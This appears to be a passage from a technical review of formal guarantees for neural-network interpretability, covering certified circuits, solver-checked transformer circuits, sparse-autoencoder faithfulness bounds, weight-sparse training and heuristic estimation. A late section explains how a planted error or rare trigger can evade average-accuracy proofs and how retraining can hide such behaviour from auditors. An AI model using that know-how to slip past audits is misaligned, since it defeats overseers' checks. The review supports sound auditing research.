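where f_G(z) is the full network's score for the correct class, f_C(z) is the circuit's score for it, and δ is a tolerance that the researcher chooses. The domain Z consists of small boxes around three images of the same class.

To check this condition, Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one larger network that feeds the same image to both. The verifier α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that the two scores never differ by more than δ. The search starts with the whole network and tries removing one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still meets the condition. The standard method, used for comparison, tests each removal only on the three images.

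| Task | Parts in the network | Average circuit found from examples | Share of those that pass the verifier | Average certified circuit | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
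| Guiding a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits all pass because the verifier approved every removal. They are only slightly larger than the example-based circuits, but finding them takes thousands of times longer. A circuit fails if a single point in the boxes breaks the tolerance, so the low pass rates of the example-based circuits don't measure how they behave on typical images. The rates also exclude the 1% to 5% of checks that ran out of time.

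The guarantee depends heavily on the size of the boxes and the choice of tolerance. When each pixel of a digit may change by up to 0.01, the certified circuit has about 16 of the 34 neurons. At 0.05 it has about 29. The tolerance for digits lets the right class's score shift by 2 points and doesn't limit the other scores, so the circuit could choose a different digit from the network. In a separate test, Hadad and colleagues required the right class to stay ahead of the runner-up by half its original margin. The standard method then found circuits of about 5 neurons, and 73% of these circuits passed. The certified circuits had about 12 neurons.

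### Replacing the rest of the network

A circuit may work only when the omitted parts are set to zero. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee, patching robustness. When the circuit processes a fixed image, its score must stay within δ of the network's score for every set of values that the full network would give the omitted parts on some input in a box around that image. This resembles the pessimal ablation in a compact proof, but the worst case covers only values that the network produces near one image.

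Depending on the task, 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zeros passed this test, as did 33% to 63% of those found with average values. Certified circuits were similar in size, except for digits, where they were smaller (17 neurons versus 19 or 20). For the colour photographs, where the tolerance was a strict 0.1, every method kept about 65 of the 72 filters, and the verifier returned no result for 31% of the comparison circuits.

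### How small a circuit can be

Researchers prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand, but a search that removes parts one at a time can stop before it finds a smaller circuit that works. Suppose one part of a network produces the right answer and two others cancel each other out. Removing either of the two alone breaks the circuit, so the search keeps all three parts, although the first would be enough.

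Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality. The weakest requires only that the circuit contain at least one part whose removal would break it. The second requires that removing any single part would break the circuit, which is true of the three-part circuit above. The third extends this to removing any group of parts, and the strictest requires that no smaller circuit anywhere in the network would work.

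They prove that a single pass of removals reaches the third grade if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. That property holds when the circuit must be robust to changes in both the input and the omitted parts, the second region contains the first, and a single input could produce any mixture of activations from two inputs. The last condition is demanding because neurons share inputs, so a mixture of activations from two images will often match no image.

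For the strictest grade, they look for groups of parts whose removal breaks the network. If the condition above holds, every working circuit must contain at least one part from each such group, so the size of the smallest set that meets this requirement is a lower limit on the size of any working circuit. Even for the digit network, checking all groups of up to three neurons takes thousands of verifier calls for one image. In some runs, the simple search had already found a circuit as small as the limit, which proves that no smaller one exists under these assumptions.

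A certified circuit identifies which parts are sufficient near a few images, but not what those parts compute. It also makes verification harder, because each query has to cover both the network and the circuit. In a compact proof, the explanation reduces the computation, whereas here it adds something to check.

### Checking a circuit against a program

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) checks what a circuit computes by comparing it with a short program. The first experiments use a transformer with about 8,000 weights and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. Its two tasks are to close a quotation with the matching quotation mark and a bracket with the matching bracket. Each task has 128 possible inputs. The quotation circuit has three connections and the bracket circuit has six.

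The checking tool is a satisfiability solver, which decides whether a list of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. Somani translates the circuit into such conditions and adds the condition that the circuit and the program make different choices. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the circuit and the program agree on the whole domain. If it finds a solution, that solution is an input on which they disagree. The proof applies to an exact-arithmetic copy of the circuit, and ordinary tests compare that copy with the software that runs the model.

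For 128 inputs a computer could simply compare every answer, as Somani acknowledges. The solver also establishes three further properties. Every connection matters for at least one input, changes that are irrelevant to the task don't affect the choice, and small changes to the final residual stream don't affect it either. The last of these covers infinitely many cases. If a model has no normalisation before its output, the choice y stays ahead of another token t whenever

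score(y) − score(t) > ε · ‖u_y − u_t‖₁

Here ε is the largest change allowed in any coordinate, u_y and u_t are the output weights of the two tokens, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Each coordinate can reduce the lead by at most ε times the absolute difference between its two weights, and the formula adds up these reductions.

Somani had to use an unusual model for any of this to work. It had a piecewise-linear version of softmax, a similar activation function in the nonlinear layer, and a new normalisation step in place of the standard one. The new normalisation caused trouble in a retrained copy of the model, where the verifier could not settle the last property for half of the inputs in each task, although it found no wrong choices. A copy with no normalisation passed at every size of change that Somani tried.

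### Why a proof about a stand-in is weaker

Attention still multiplies pairs of numbers that depend on the input, and at the width of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, translating it directly for a solver produces a problem too hard to solve. Somani works around this by recording a circuit's outputs on a limited set of simplified inputs, training a small ReLU network to reproduce them, and using the solver to check whether a candidate program ever disagrees with that network.

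For a circuit that tracks quotation marks, the candidate program matched every example available when it was selected, but the solver found a disagreement on an input made up of an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The program chose a double quotation mark, while the stand-in and the original circuit chose a single one. The program's answer looks like the correct way to close the quotation, so the circuit may be wrong here, and a faithful explanation would have to reproduce the error. For a circuit that counts brackets, the solver proved agreement on every simplified input.

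That second result is a proof about the program and the stand-in. Extending it to the network requires that the stand-in give the same answers as the circuit and that the circuit give the same answers as the network. Both have been checked only on examples, so even though the proof is valid, the network may behave differently on an input that nobody tested.

Comparing the stand-in with the circuit on every input in the domain would show whether their outputs match. But the circuit's outputs could be compared directly with the program's, without a stand-in. Either comparison checks only the circuit's outputs, not how it computes them.

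### Building a circuit that a solver can handle

Somani also tried to verify a circuit inside a model of GPT-2's size. The model was trained with the straight-line attention and activation functions, and removing its normalisation steps afterwards raised its loss by only 0.0087. Somani then searched this model for small circuits. A quotation circuit with 17 connections made the same choice as the model on 511 of 512 new prompts. A bracket circuit matched on all 512, but only by keeping all 144 of the model's attention heads.

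Somani then replaced two attention heads from the quotation circuit with short programs that compute which positions to attend to from the tokens and their positions, and further trained only those heads' weights. A new search found a circuit with three connections, running from the embedding through the first nonlinear layer and one program head to the output. All four properties held on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, and checking them took 67 seconds. The check went through the prompts one at a time, so the agreement part is in effect brute force in exact arithmetic. The solver also found an input outside the list on which the agreement fails.

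The verified circuit doesn't explain how the full model closes quotations. When Somani removed both original heads without installing the programs, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it has another way to do the task. In an earlier attempt, Somani retrained the whole model after installing the programs. The model then answered every prompt correctly, but removing the programs changed none of its answers. Somani says the proofs apply only to a modified model and the listed prompts.

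### The faithfulness gap

Ladner and Althoff leave the language model unchanged and verify its replacement networks. For a region H of activations at one layer, they ask for the smallest δ such that

|h − SAE(h)| ≤ δ, or |MLP(h) − TC(h)| ≤ δ, in every coordinate, for every h in H

where SAE is the sparse autoencoder, MLP is the model's own nonlinear layer and TC is the transcoder that imitates it. This δ is the faithfulness gap. Nobody can usually compute it exactly, so they trap it between two numbers. A search for bad points in the region gives a lower limit, and a verifier gives an upper limit, the certified bound.

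Ladner and Althoff built the regions from paraphrases. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and, in each, chose a target word that has many meanings. They replaced words before it with synonyms, or had a language model rephrase the sentence, and recorded the activations at the target word. The region for a sentence is the smallest box that contains all these activations.

The autoencoder for GPT-2 has 24,576 features, compared with 768 coordinates in the residual stream, so a simple verifier would have to track a set with 24,576 dimensions. But only one step in an autoencoder is nonlinear. Once the verifier has bounded each feature's activation function between straight lines, it can multiply the encoder and decoder into a single 768 × 768 matrix without building the larger set. A typical check of one sentence at one layer took 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

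### How paraphrases change the features

An interpretation of a language model usually starts from the strongest features on a given word. Ladner and Althoff measured the overlap between the 20 strongest features before and after a change by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. In its worst layer, GPT-2's autoencoder scored 0.27 (eight or nine shared features) when the region allowed for one synonym and 0.05 (about two) when it allowed for a full rephrasing. With one synonym, GPT-2's transcoder scored highest, at 0.70 in its worst layer. The replacement networks of the four other model families (Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and a distilled Qwen model) scored from 0.37 to 0.62.

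The researchers got these scores by searching each box for the point that changed the features most, not by testing real sentences. Nearly all of a box lies away from the activations that define it. With two paraphrases, for example, the box has two real activations at opposite corners, while the other corners mix coordinates from both. The paper's main example, a request to culture a sample with laboratory equipment, has the same limitation. Replacing "someone" with "somebody" helps define the box, and a search inside it found a point where all four biological features dropped out of the top eight. An auditor reading the features at that point would miss the danger, but no sentence is known to produce that point.

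Some of the feature changes may also be accurate. GPT-2's own next-word prediction changed for 21% of the paraphrases with one synonym, so a good replacement network's features should sometimes change too.

### Later layers and retrained autoencoders

For GPT-2's autoencoder, the certified bound in layer 1 is typically below 1, about as much as the model's own activations vary under such changes. It grows so much in later layers that Ladner and Althoff doubt the features can support meaningful interpretations. The lower bound from searching for bad points also grows, so loose verification can't fully explain the growth. Transcoders generally have larger gaps than autoencoders, and the gap also widens with depth in the other model families, some of which use activation functions that are harder to enclose. Llama's autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest of its 131,072 features, and for almost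 all of them the verifier could not decide whether they would be among the 32 after a full rephrasing.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 with an added penalty on the size of the error region that a verifier computes. The certified bound fell by about 90%. The number of features active on a typical word also fell, from 74 to 14, which makes the output easier to read but may mean the autoencoder no longer represents some information.

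The remaining bound is still large, with a median of about 50, while in a typical region no coordinate moved more than 0.7 from the centre. For a quarter of the test sentences, the bound was above 870. The researchers also tested boxes with the same width in every coordinate, which show where the training helps. The table gives the median certified bound.

| Largest change in each coordinate | Original autoencoder | Trained on the worst points found | Trained with the verifier's error region |
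|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 41 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 174 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 25,600 | 18,102 |

The retrained autoencoder is worse than the original with the smallest boxes. A bound of 30 over such a small region is probably mostly ordinary reconstruction error, which retraining increased in exchange for stability.

The effect on interpretation was small. Of the 20 strongest features on a word, only two or three provably stay in the top 20 throughout the region. A feature passes this test if fewer than 20 others could overtake it. The true number could be higher, because the verifier uses each feature's exact range but compares its minimum with the maximums of all the others, and possibly no single activation produces all these values at once. Ladner and Althoff attribute the result mainly to GPT-2, which is not very stable under paraphrase.

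### Chaining the layers together

Each of these guarantees covers one layer, and only for activations inside a box around the sampled ones. An unsampled paraphrase might produce an activation outside the box, where the guarantee does not apply. A stronger result would track every allowed choice of synonyms from the input through the model, but the verifier's enclosures become too loose after several blocks.

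Ladner and Althoff propose to verify the blocks one at a time and join the results. The verifier would have to show that each block maps every activation in its input box to an output inside the next block's box. If this held for all the blocks, the boxes would contain every activation that the allowed sentences could produce, and the guarantee for each replacement network would apply. The boxes would grow from layer to layer, but the replacement networks' errors wouldn't build up as they do in the crosscoder proof, because each network is compared with the model's own activations.

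This doesn't work yet. For layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are about five times too small to contain what arrives from the previous block. The table suggests that enlarging them would make the bounds much looser, since going from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the bound for the best retrained autoencoder by about 190. A larger box at one layer can also force larger boxes at later layers. The researchers suggest using more computation to get tighter bounds or retraining parts of the language model to make it more stable.

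### Are these the first formal guarantees?

Ladner and Althoff say that, to the best of their knowledge, their results are the first formal guarantees for mechanistic interpretability of large language models. The claim is reasonable in a narrow sense, because the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues concern a network with 8,320 weights, and Hadad and colleagues verify circuits in image networks. The crosscoder proof also gives only vacuous bounds for a whole language model, with measurements in place of a proved limit for a single layer.

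Ladner and Althoff seem to be the first to verify the replacement networks of ordinary pretrained language models over continuous regions, and they did so for models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. The closest earlier work is Somani's paper of July 2026, which came out about two months before theirs and which they don't cite. It contains formal proofs about a circuit in a model of GPT-2's size, so their claim to be first is wrong if read broadly. However, Somani's proofs cover a list of 1,280 prompts, and the model had been altered to make the proofs possible.

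The wording still suggests more than the results support. The certificate covers only the error of one replacement network at one layer, near one sentence. It doesn't establish that a feature's label is right, that the features include everything important, or that the model will behave in any particular way.

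## Training networks to be easier to verify

When a proof gives a poor bound, a researcher can look for a better explanation of the network or change the network to fit the existing explanation. Somani altered a model of GPT-2's size until a solver could handle one of its circuits. Gross expects proofs about large models to depend on such changes. He told Filan that he saw little hope of compact proofs about deployed models as they are, beyond running the model and merging a few almost identical inputs. He thought there was a chance for very high-stakes uses, where developers might be willing to retrain a model to match whatever partial explanation researchers have.

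Changing a network can be easier than explaining it because a proof has to account for every part, including parts that do nothing useful. In the network that finds the largest number, the attention scores come from a product of four matrices. Gross described one simple pattern, a measure of each number's size, that accounts for nearly all of this product, and he thinks the network would do slightly better with that pattern alone. The rest looks random. Gross and colleagues call such a remainder structureless noise and consider the way it compounds a key challenge for compact proofs. The noise can be removed without being understood, but if it stays, the proof has to show with little computation that it is harmless on every input.

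The worst-case error can be much smaller for a neuron with a few large weights than for one with many small weights. Suppose a neuron reads 2,048 numbers, each with a weight of 0.02, and the explanation may get each number wrong by 0.1 in either direction. In the worst case, the errors all point the same way and the neuron's input is wrong by 2,048 × 0.02 × 0.1, or about 4.1. If the signs of the errors are unrelated, most of the errors cancel and a typical total is about 0.09. If the neuron instead has only four nonzero weights, each 0.45, the typical error is still about 0.09, but the worst case is only 0.18.

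Each zero weight removes one term from the worst-case sum, along with possible interactions between inputs. A neuron with 2,048 nonzero weights has about 2.1 million pairs of inputs that might affect each other, while a neuron with four nonzero weights has six.

### Forcing most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models similar to GPT-2 on Python code, with most weights exactly zero. After every training step, the program keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update is large enough. The share of nonzero weights falls gradually, usually over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The program also sets about three quarters of the activations to zero at each point in the network.

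Researchers can fix the number of nonzero weights and make the model wider, which leaves fewer nonzero weights per neuron. Wider models predicted code better and were easier to interpret. The model keeps one dense part, a table that adds a score for each possible next token based only on the current token, so the sparse weights don't have to memorise which tokens often follow each other. The table would cause little trouble for a proof, because a program can look up its contribution exactly.

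To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they used a learned search to find the smallest set of model parts that reaches a loss of 0.15 when all other parts are frozen at their average activation. That loss corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. When sparse and dense models predicted ordinary code equally well, circuits from the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections.

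### How the model closes a string

In one task, the model must close a string with the same quotation mark that opened it. The full circuit for this task has 12 nodes (neurons, attention channels, and places where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream) and nine connections.

Two neurons in the first nonlinear layer start the computation. One is positive at any opening quotation mark, single or double, so it marks the position. The other is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one, so it records the type. In a later layer, an attention head uses the position signal to attend from the last token of the string to the opening mark. The head copies the type signal from there, which raises the score of the matching closing mark.

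A proof could follow the same steps. It would have to show that the head puts enough weight on the opening mark for every string in the domain, and that nothing else in the model outweighs the copied signal. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. The proof would also have to bound whatever arrives through the others. A dense model would have thousands of such connections, so this is an improvement, but softmax and normalisation are as hard to bound here as in any transformer. Sparsity also helps less as depth grows. If every unit takes input from four others, an output can depend on as many as 4,096 inputs after six layers.

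Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by ablation. Keeping only the circuit preserved performance on the task, and deleting the circuit from the full model badly damaged performance. They did not prove a bound on any of their models.

Their account of another circuit passed a harder test by predicting the model's mistakes. To decide whether to close one list bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. A very long nested list should therefore dilute the average and lead the model to close too few brackets. This happened in the full model and in dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a code comment caused the opposite mistake, closing too many.

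The researchers studied three circuits by hand, choosing them because they seemed simple, and each took about a day of work. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Leo Gao's 2025 announcement of the paper, asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

### Circuits that the search invents

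*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, by a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme, repeated the work on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, but only some did on a third. The circuits looked interpretable but often did not match what the full model was doing.

One check used a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. No model would learn this from stories, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of the answers right. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. The search can apparently force almost any simple answer by deleting certain combinations of parts.

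Another check used sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". If the two people always have opposite genders, a circuit can answer by finding the gender of the first name or by reversing the gender of the second. The researcher ran the search 100 times on opposite-gender sentences, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those same-gender sentences right, so it can't have been reversing the second name. Some nodes also changed meaning after the search deleted the parts around them.

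These failures don't show that weight-sparse training is a bad idea, and the researcher attributes them to the search. The experiments replaced deleted parts with zeros. Gao and colleagues used average values instead, which the researcher thinks may give more faithful but larger circuits. In a comment on the post, another researcher recommended deleting parts at random or in the most damaging combinations. The second option is close to the pessimal ablation in a compact proof, and it would keep the search from benefiting from a convenient choice.

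*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids the search by examining weights one at a time. It tests a sparse coding model from Gao's team, a matched pair of sparse and dense story models, and an ordinary dense model, Pythia-70m. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be interpreted individually, far more than in the dense ones. This is encouraging for proofs, which have to cover the whole network, but the evidence is experimental, and interpreting a weight does not bound its effect.

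### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. They could not scale the sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

Much of the inefficiency of training sparse networks comes from hardware. Graphics chips have specialised units for multiplying dense blocks of numbers, and networks with scattered nonzero weights can't use them efficiently. On Nvidia's H100, those units perform about 989 trillion half-precision operations per second, against about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Training also includes dense steps, because it computes updates for all the weights before selecting which to keep. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for scattered weights would need extra space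 for wiring and could not match the efficiency of dense computation. They don't expect sparse networks to reach frontier capabilities.

Running a sparse model on every input takes at least 100 times as much compute as running a comparable dense model on the same inputs. A compact proof about the sparse model would therefore have to be at least 100 times shorter than its brute-force proof just to match the compute needed to test the dense model exhaustively.

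To apply the method to an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside it and connect the two with "bridges". At each layer, a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training also includes mixed runs, which start in one model and finish in the other, and penalises any difference between their predictions and the dense model's. In effect, each bridge is a sparse autoencoder whose features are the activations of a working sparse model.

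In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into a four-layer dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a signal that predicts colons had a weaker effect. These are preliminary results from two tasks. A proof about the sparse model would cover the dense one only if someone also bounded the error of every bridge, and autoencoders and transcoders have the same difficulty.

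### Shrinking the noise

Fine-tuning offers an easier way to remove terms from a bound. In 2025, Gross told Filan that he was advising projects that fine-tune networks to suppress noise that does nothing useful, in the hope that researchers could then prove things about the networks. He described this as work in progress and gave no results.

The idea needs an explanation to start from. Suppose researchers can write a trained matrix W as S + N, where S is the part they can explain and N is the rest. One simple approach would be to continue training with a penalty on N:

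loss + λ · (sum of the squares of the entries of N)

A larger λ pushes N closer to zero, while the ordinary loss resists any change that damages the network's answers.

Small reductions in the remainder's possible effect can greatly improve a guarantee. In the four-input example from the section on what a proof consists of, the proof could not guarantee one answer because the remainder could shift its lead of 0.6 by up to 1.0. If fine-tuning reduced that limit to 0.5, the proof would cover that answer too, and the guarantee would rise from 75% to 100%.

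The savings are larger when matrices are multiplied together, as the four matrices behind the attention scores are. If each matrix is the sum of an explained part S and an unexplained part N, their product expands into 16 terms. Only one term contains no N, and the proof may have to bound the other 15. Halving every N roughly halves the terms with a single N and shrinks those with more than one N further, while setting every N to zero removes all 15.

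In the closest thing to a large-scale test, Somani removed normalisation, which is hard to verify but is not noise, from the GPT-2-sized model by gradually weakening all 25 normalisation steps during 5,000 extra steps of training. Fine-tuning can therefore remove a component that the original training relied on, with little downside. It is not yet known whether it can also remove noise spread through every matrix, where nobody can say in advance exactly which numbers are useless.

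Such training can also remove too much. Activity that counts as noise in an explanation of how a model handles quotation marks may be how it handles brackets. A penalty on everything outside a narrow explanation would erase most of the model's abilities, so it suits networks whose explanation covers all their tasks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* avoids this problem by penalising unexplained interactions in the crosscoder and leaving the language model unchanged, but the proof must then still account for the model's own noise.

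### Making interference regular

Gross distinguishes useless noise from interference, which occurs when a circuit that matters for one task slightly disturbs another. Fine-tuning can't shrink that circuit to zero without losing the ability it supports. He proposes making the interference systematic so that a short argument can bound it.

Gross's example was a collection of random directions in a space with many dimensions. Two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a network can store many more features than it has dimensions with little overlap between them. (The overlap of two vectors of length 1 is their dot product, which is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are the same.) Because some pairs could still overlap more, a program has to check every pair to establish the largest overlap. Gross said that doing this faster for random vectors would mean solving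 open problems in theoretical computer science, and that the alternative is to choose the vectors by a rule.

One standard rule for generating vectors with provably small overlap uses quadratic formulas modulo a prime, here 29. Each vector has 841 positions, divided into 29 blocks of 29. The vector for the formula f(x) = ax² + bx + c has the value 1/√29 at position f(x) modulo 29 in block x, and zeros everywhere else. There are 29 choices for each of a, b and c, which gives 24,389 vectors of length 1. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two values of x, because their difference has at most two roots. Two different vectors therefore share at most two nonzero positions, so their overlap (dot product) is at most 2/29, or 0.069. This bound holds for all 297 million pairs, so none has to be checked individually.

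These numbers are close to the 24,576 features and 768 coordinates of GPT-2's autoencoder. The table compares the construction with the same number of random vectors.

| | Random directions | Directions from quadratics |
|---|---|---|
| Typical overlap | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Largest overlap | About 0.2 | 0.069 |
| Work to establish the largest overlap | About 250 billion multiplications | Comparing 20 million entries with the formula |
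| Equally strong features that a proof can always tell from inactive ones, using only the largest overlap | 2 | 14 |

The last row shows the benefit and limit of the regular arrangement. To check whether a feature is active, the network takes the dot product of its activations with that feature's direction. An active feature of strength 1 contributes 1, and the others contribute their overlaps. With 14 active features from the regular set, the result for an inactive feature is at most 14 × 2/29 = 0.97, so no inactive feature can be mistaken for an active one. With 15, the worst case exceeds 1. GPT-2's original autoencoder has about 74 active features on a typical word, so even perfectly regular directions would not give a guarantee for that many without a finer argument.

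A trained network would match the rule only approximately, but the proof could still hold. If each vector is within a distance η of its ideal version, each overlap changes by at most 2η + η², and one pass over the vectors is enough to find η.

A smaller experiment would be to retrain the modular addition network towards equal weights and evenly spaced phases, since its task already favours phases that go all the way round the circle. That would bring the proved error bound closer to the actual error without requiring any new insight into how the layer works.

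This approach may be harder to apply to language models. In modular addition, the network needs the information in the angles between the directions that represent numbers, and a rule that makes every pair of directions almost perpendicular would destroy it. If language models use angles in a similar way, for instance to keep related words close together, a regular arrangement would have to preserve those relations and regularise only the accidental ones. Gross said he had not met a fundamental obstacle to the approach, but he presented it as a proposal and did not describe any network on which it had been tried.

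### Training for the verifier

Verification researchers have for years changed networks to suit their tools. Certified training lowers an upper limit on the loss over a whole region around each example, such as all images in which no pixel differs by more than a small amount, whereas ordinary training lowers the loss on the example itself. It computes this limit by bound propagation, often with simple intervals. Each update favours weights that keep the intervals narrow, so a fast but crude verifier may be enough for the finished network.

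Another method penalizes unstable ReLUs during training. The input to such a neuron lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u, so −l × u is positive. Penalizing this product pushes each range towards one side of zero. Reducing the number of unstable neurons from 40 to 20 lowers the maximum number of on/off patterns from about a trillion to about a million.

Making neurons stable limits what a ReLU network can compute, because the network can only bend where a neuron switches on or off. If all the neurons are stable throughout a region, the network is linear there. That is acceptable in a small box around one photograph, where the answer should stay the same, but useless over a whole domain. A network for modular addition with no unstable neurons would be linear on all its inputs, and when He and colleagues made their network's neurons linear, its accuracy fell to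 chance. For a theorem about average accuracy, training would have to make neurons stable within each case of the proof and let them switch between cases, so the researcher would need to know the cases before training.

Certified training also lowers ordinary accuracy. The two provably robust classifiers of small colour photographs described earlier reached at most about 85%, while normally trained classifiers exceed 95% on the same test set.

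The same approach can make a replacement network easier to verify, as Ladner and Althoff found when they retrained GPT-2's autoencoder with a penalty on its error region. It is much less clear how to apply it to a whole language model, because the verifier's bounds are too loose to guide training much.

Changing the architecture may be more practical. When Somani replaced softmax and the usual activation function and removed normalisation, the loss of the GPT-2-sized model rose from 3.134 to 3.206, or about 2%. Versions with a specially designed substitute for normalisation had losses up to 0.196 higher than the original. In a smaller model, Somani counted the logical conditions a solver needed for each connection in a circuit that closes quotations. The count was about 113,000 with the substitute normalisation, 66,000 without any, and 31,000 in a version that also replaced learned attention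 with short programs. These changes carry a much smaller penalty than weight sparsity, but they only make an existing explanation easier to check and don't provide one.

### Behaviour that moves elsewhere

Any method that trains against a measurement can lower the measurement without achieving the method's purpose. Here, a penalty on unexplained behaviour might move that behaviour somewhere the penalty doesn't apply.

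Somani saw this happen even in the transformer of about 8,000 weights. After ordinary retraining, the network could work without the programs that had replaced some of its attention heads, as in the larger model. Penalizing this during training made each program necessary, but part of the computation moved into a later head. The circuits were free of learned attention only after Somani replaced that head too and suppressed the programs during training, separately and together, in the circuit as well as in the full model. Gradient descent produced all of this by lowering a loss, and nothing in the training data encouraged concealment.

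A compact proof protects against part of this problem because it covers the whole network. If a computation moves out of the explained part, the remainder grows and the bound falls. An experiment that freezes the remainder at its average would not detect the change. Penalizing large weights is also safer than penalizing large activations, since weights are the same for every input, while parts of a model that respond strongly to a rare trigger may have small activations on ordinary text.

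The protection is incomplete because the theorems bound only average accuracy. A proof that the largest-number network is at least 95% accurate allows up to about 839,000 wrong sequences out of 16.8 million, and a deliberately planted error could be one of them. Retraining could raise the proved bound without removing that error. Ruling it out would require a bound of exactly 100% or a separate theorem about the worst-case input.

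Retraining also changes the model being studied. If a deployed model has a harmful behavior, fine-tuning away the model's unexplained parts might remove the behavior, leave it unchanged or destroy the evidence of it. The proof would then apply to the new model, and an auditor could learn little from it about the old one.

### Models that developers would deploy

A proof about a retrained network is only useful to people who use that network. Few developers would accept a model that costs 100 times as much to run, so weight-sparse models are more likely to be studied than deployed. Gao and colleagues hope to build a series of them with abilities up to GPT-3's level, and to look for the same circuit patterns in frontier models. They also suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. That would take less computation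 than covering everything the model does, but any guarantee would apply only to those inputs and would still depend on the bridges.

Some changes that make networks easier to verify may be made for commercial reasons. Gross pointed to DeepSeek-V3, which uses only some of its weights for each token. It has between 600 and 700 billion weights, but he estimated that a proof should be about as long as one for a model with about 40 billion. The brute-force proof gets shorter too, because the model takes less computation to run, so the change doesn't make an explanation any more valuable.

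For critical systems, Gross would go further than retraining. He told Filan that developers should simplify a messy model, extract what they can understand, and have an AI system write a new program that works on the same principles and is much easier to verify. He advised against committing to deploy the messy model first and then trying to prove things about it.

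## Replacing worst-case bounds with estimates and random checks

Retraining makes a network easier to prove things about, but it also changes the network. Researchers could instead leave the network alone and accept something weaker than a proof. They would still reason exactly about the parts they understand, but treat the unexplained remainder as random noise and estimate its typical size instead of bounding its largest possible size.

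In the four-input example from the section on what a proof consists of, the proof had to count the fourth input as wrong because, in the worst case, the remainder could cancel the input's lead of 0.6. The remainder's actual values on the four inputs were −0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.2. If it follows a bell curve with that spread (a standard deviation of about 0.16), the chance that it cancels that lead is below 1 in 10,000, so an estimate would count the input as right.

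That answer depends on the assumption that nothing makes the remainder unusually harmful on this input. Since 2022, the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, has studied when such assumptions are reasonable and how to correct them.

### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from the way mathematicians make good guesses about statements they can't prove. Among the whole numbers up to N, a fraction of about 1/ln N are prime. Nobody can prove how often x and x + 2 are both prime. If nothing is known about how the two events are related, the natural guess is to multiply their probabilities, which gives about N/(ln N)² such pairs. Between 10,000 and 10,100, that is about one pair. This default is the presumption of independence:

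E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y], unless someone points out a relation between X and Y

The guess can be revised. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. The same default gives the same number of prime pairs x and x + 1, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Nothing in the original calculation indicated this problem. Christiano and colleagues point out that the probabilities in such an argument measure uncertainty due to chance and don't account for the possibility that somebody has missed a relation.

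A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a precisely defined quantity X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns a best guess, Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ). Unlike a proof checker, which gives a verdict only when it receives a valid proof, an estimator always returns a number, even with no arguments, and any new argument can change the estimate.

One example is a small logic circuit with three random input bits, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two earlier gates is 1. Treating every gate as independent gives each of the two a 3/8 probability of being 1, so the estimated probability that the circuit outputs 1 is 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or about 47%. The true probability is 1/4. The two gates share an input and are both 1 a quarter of the time, whereas independence implies 9/64. Given an argument that accounts for this correlation, the estimate becomes 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 1/4 = 1/4, which is correct.

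Christiano and colleagues list properties that a good estimator should have. The estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates. Repeated or irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate. The estimator should also respect proofs, so given a proof that X is at least zero, its estimate of X can't be negative. That last property would let researchers combine a proof about the structured part of a network with a guess about the rest.

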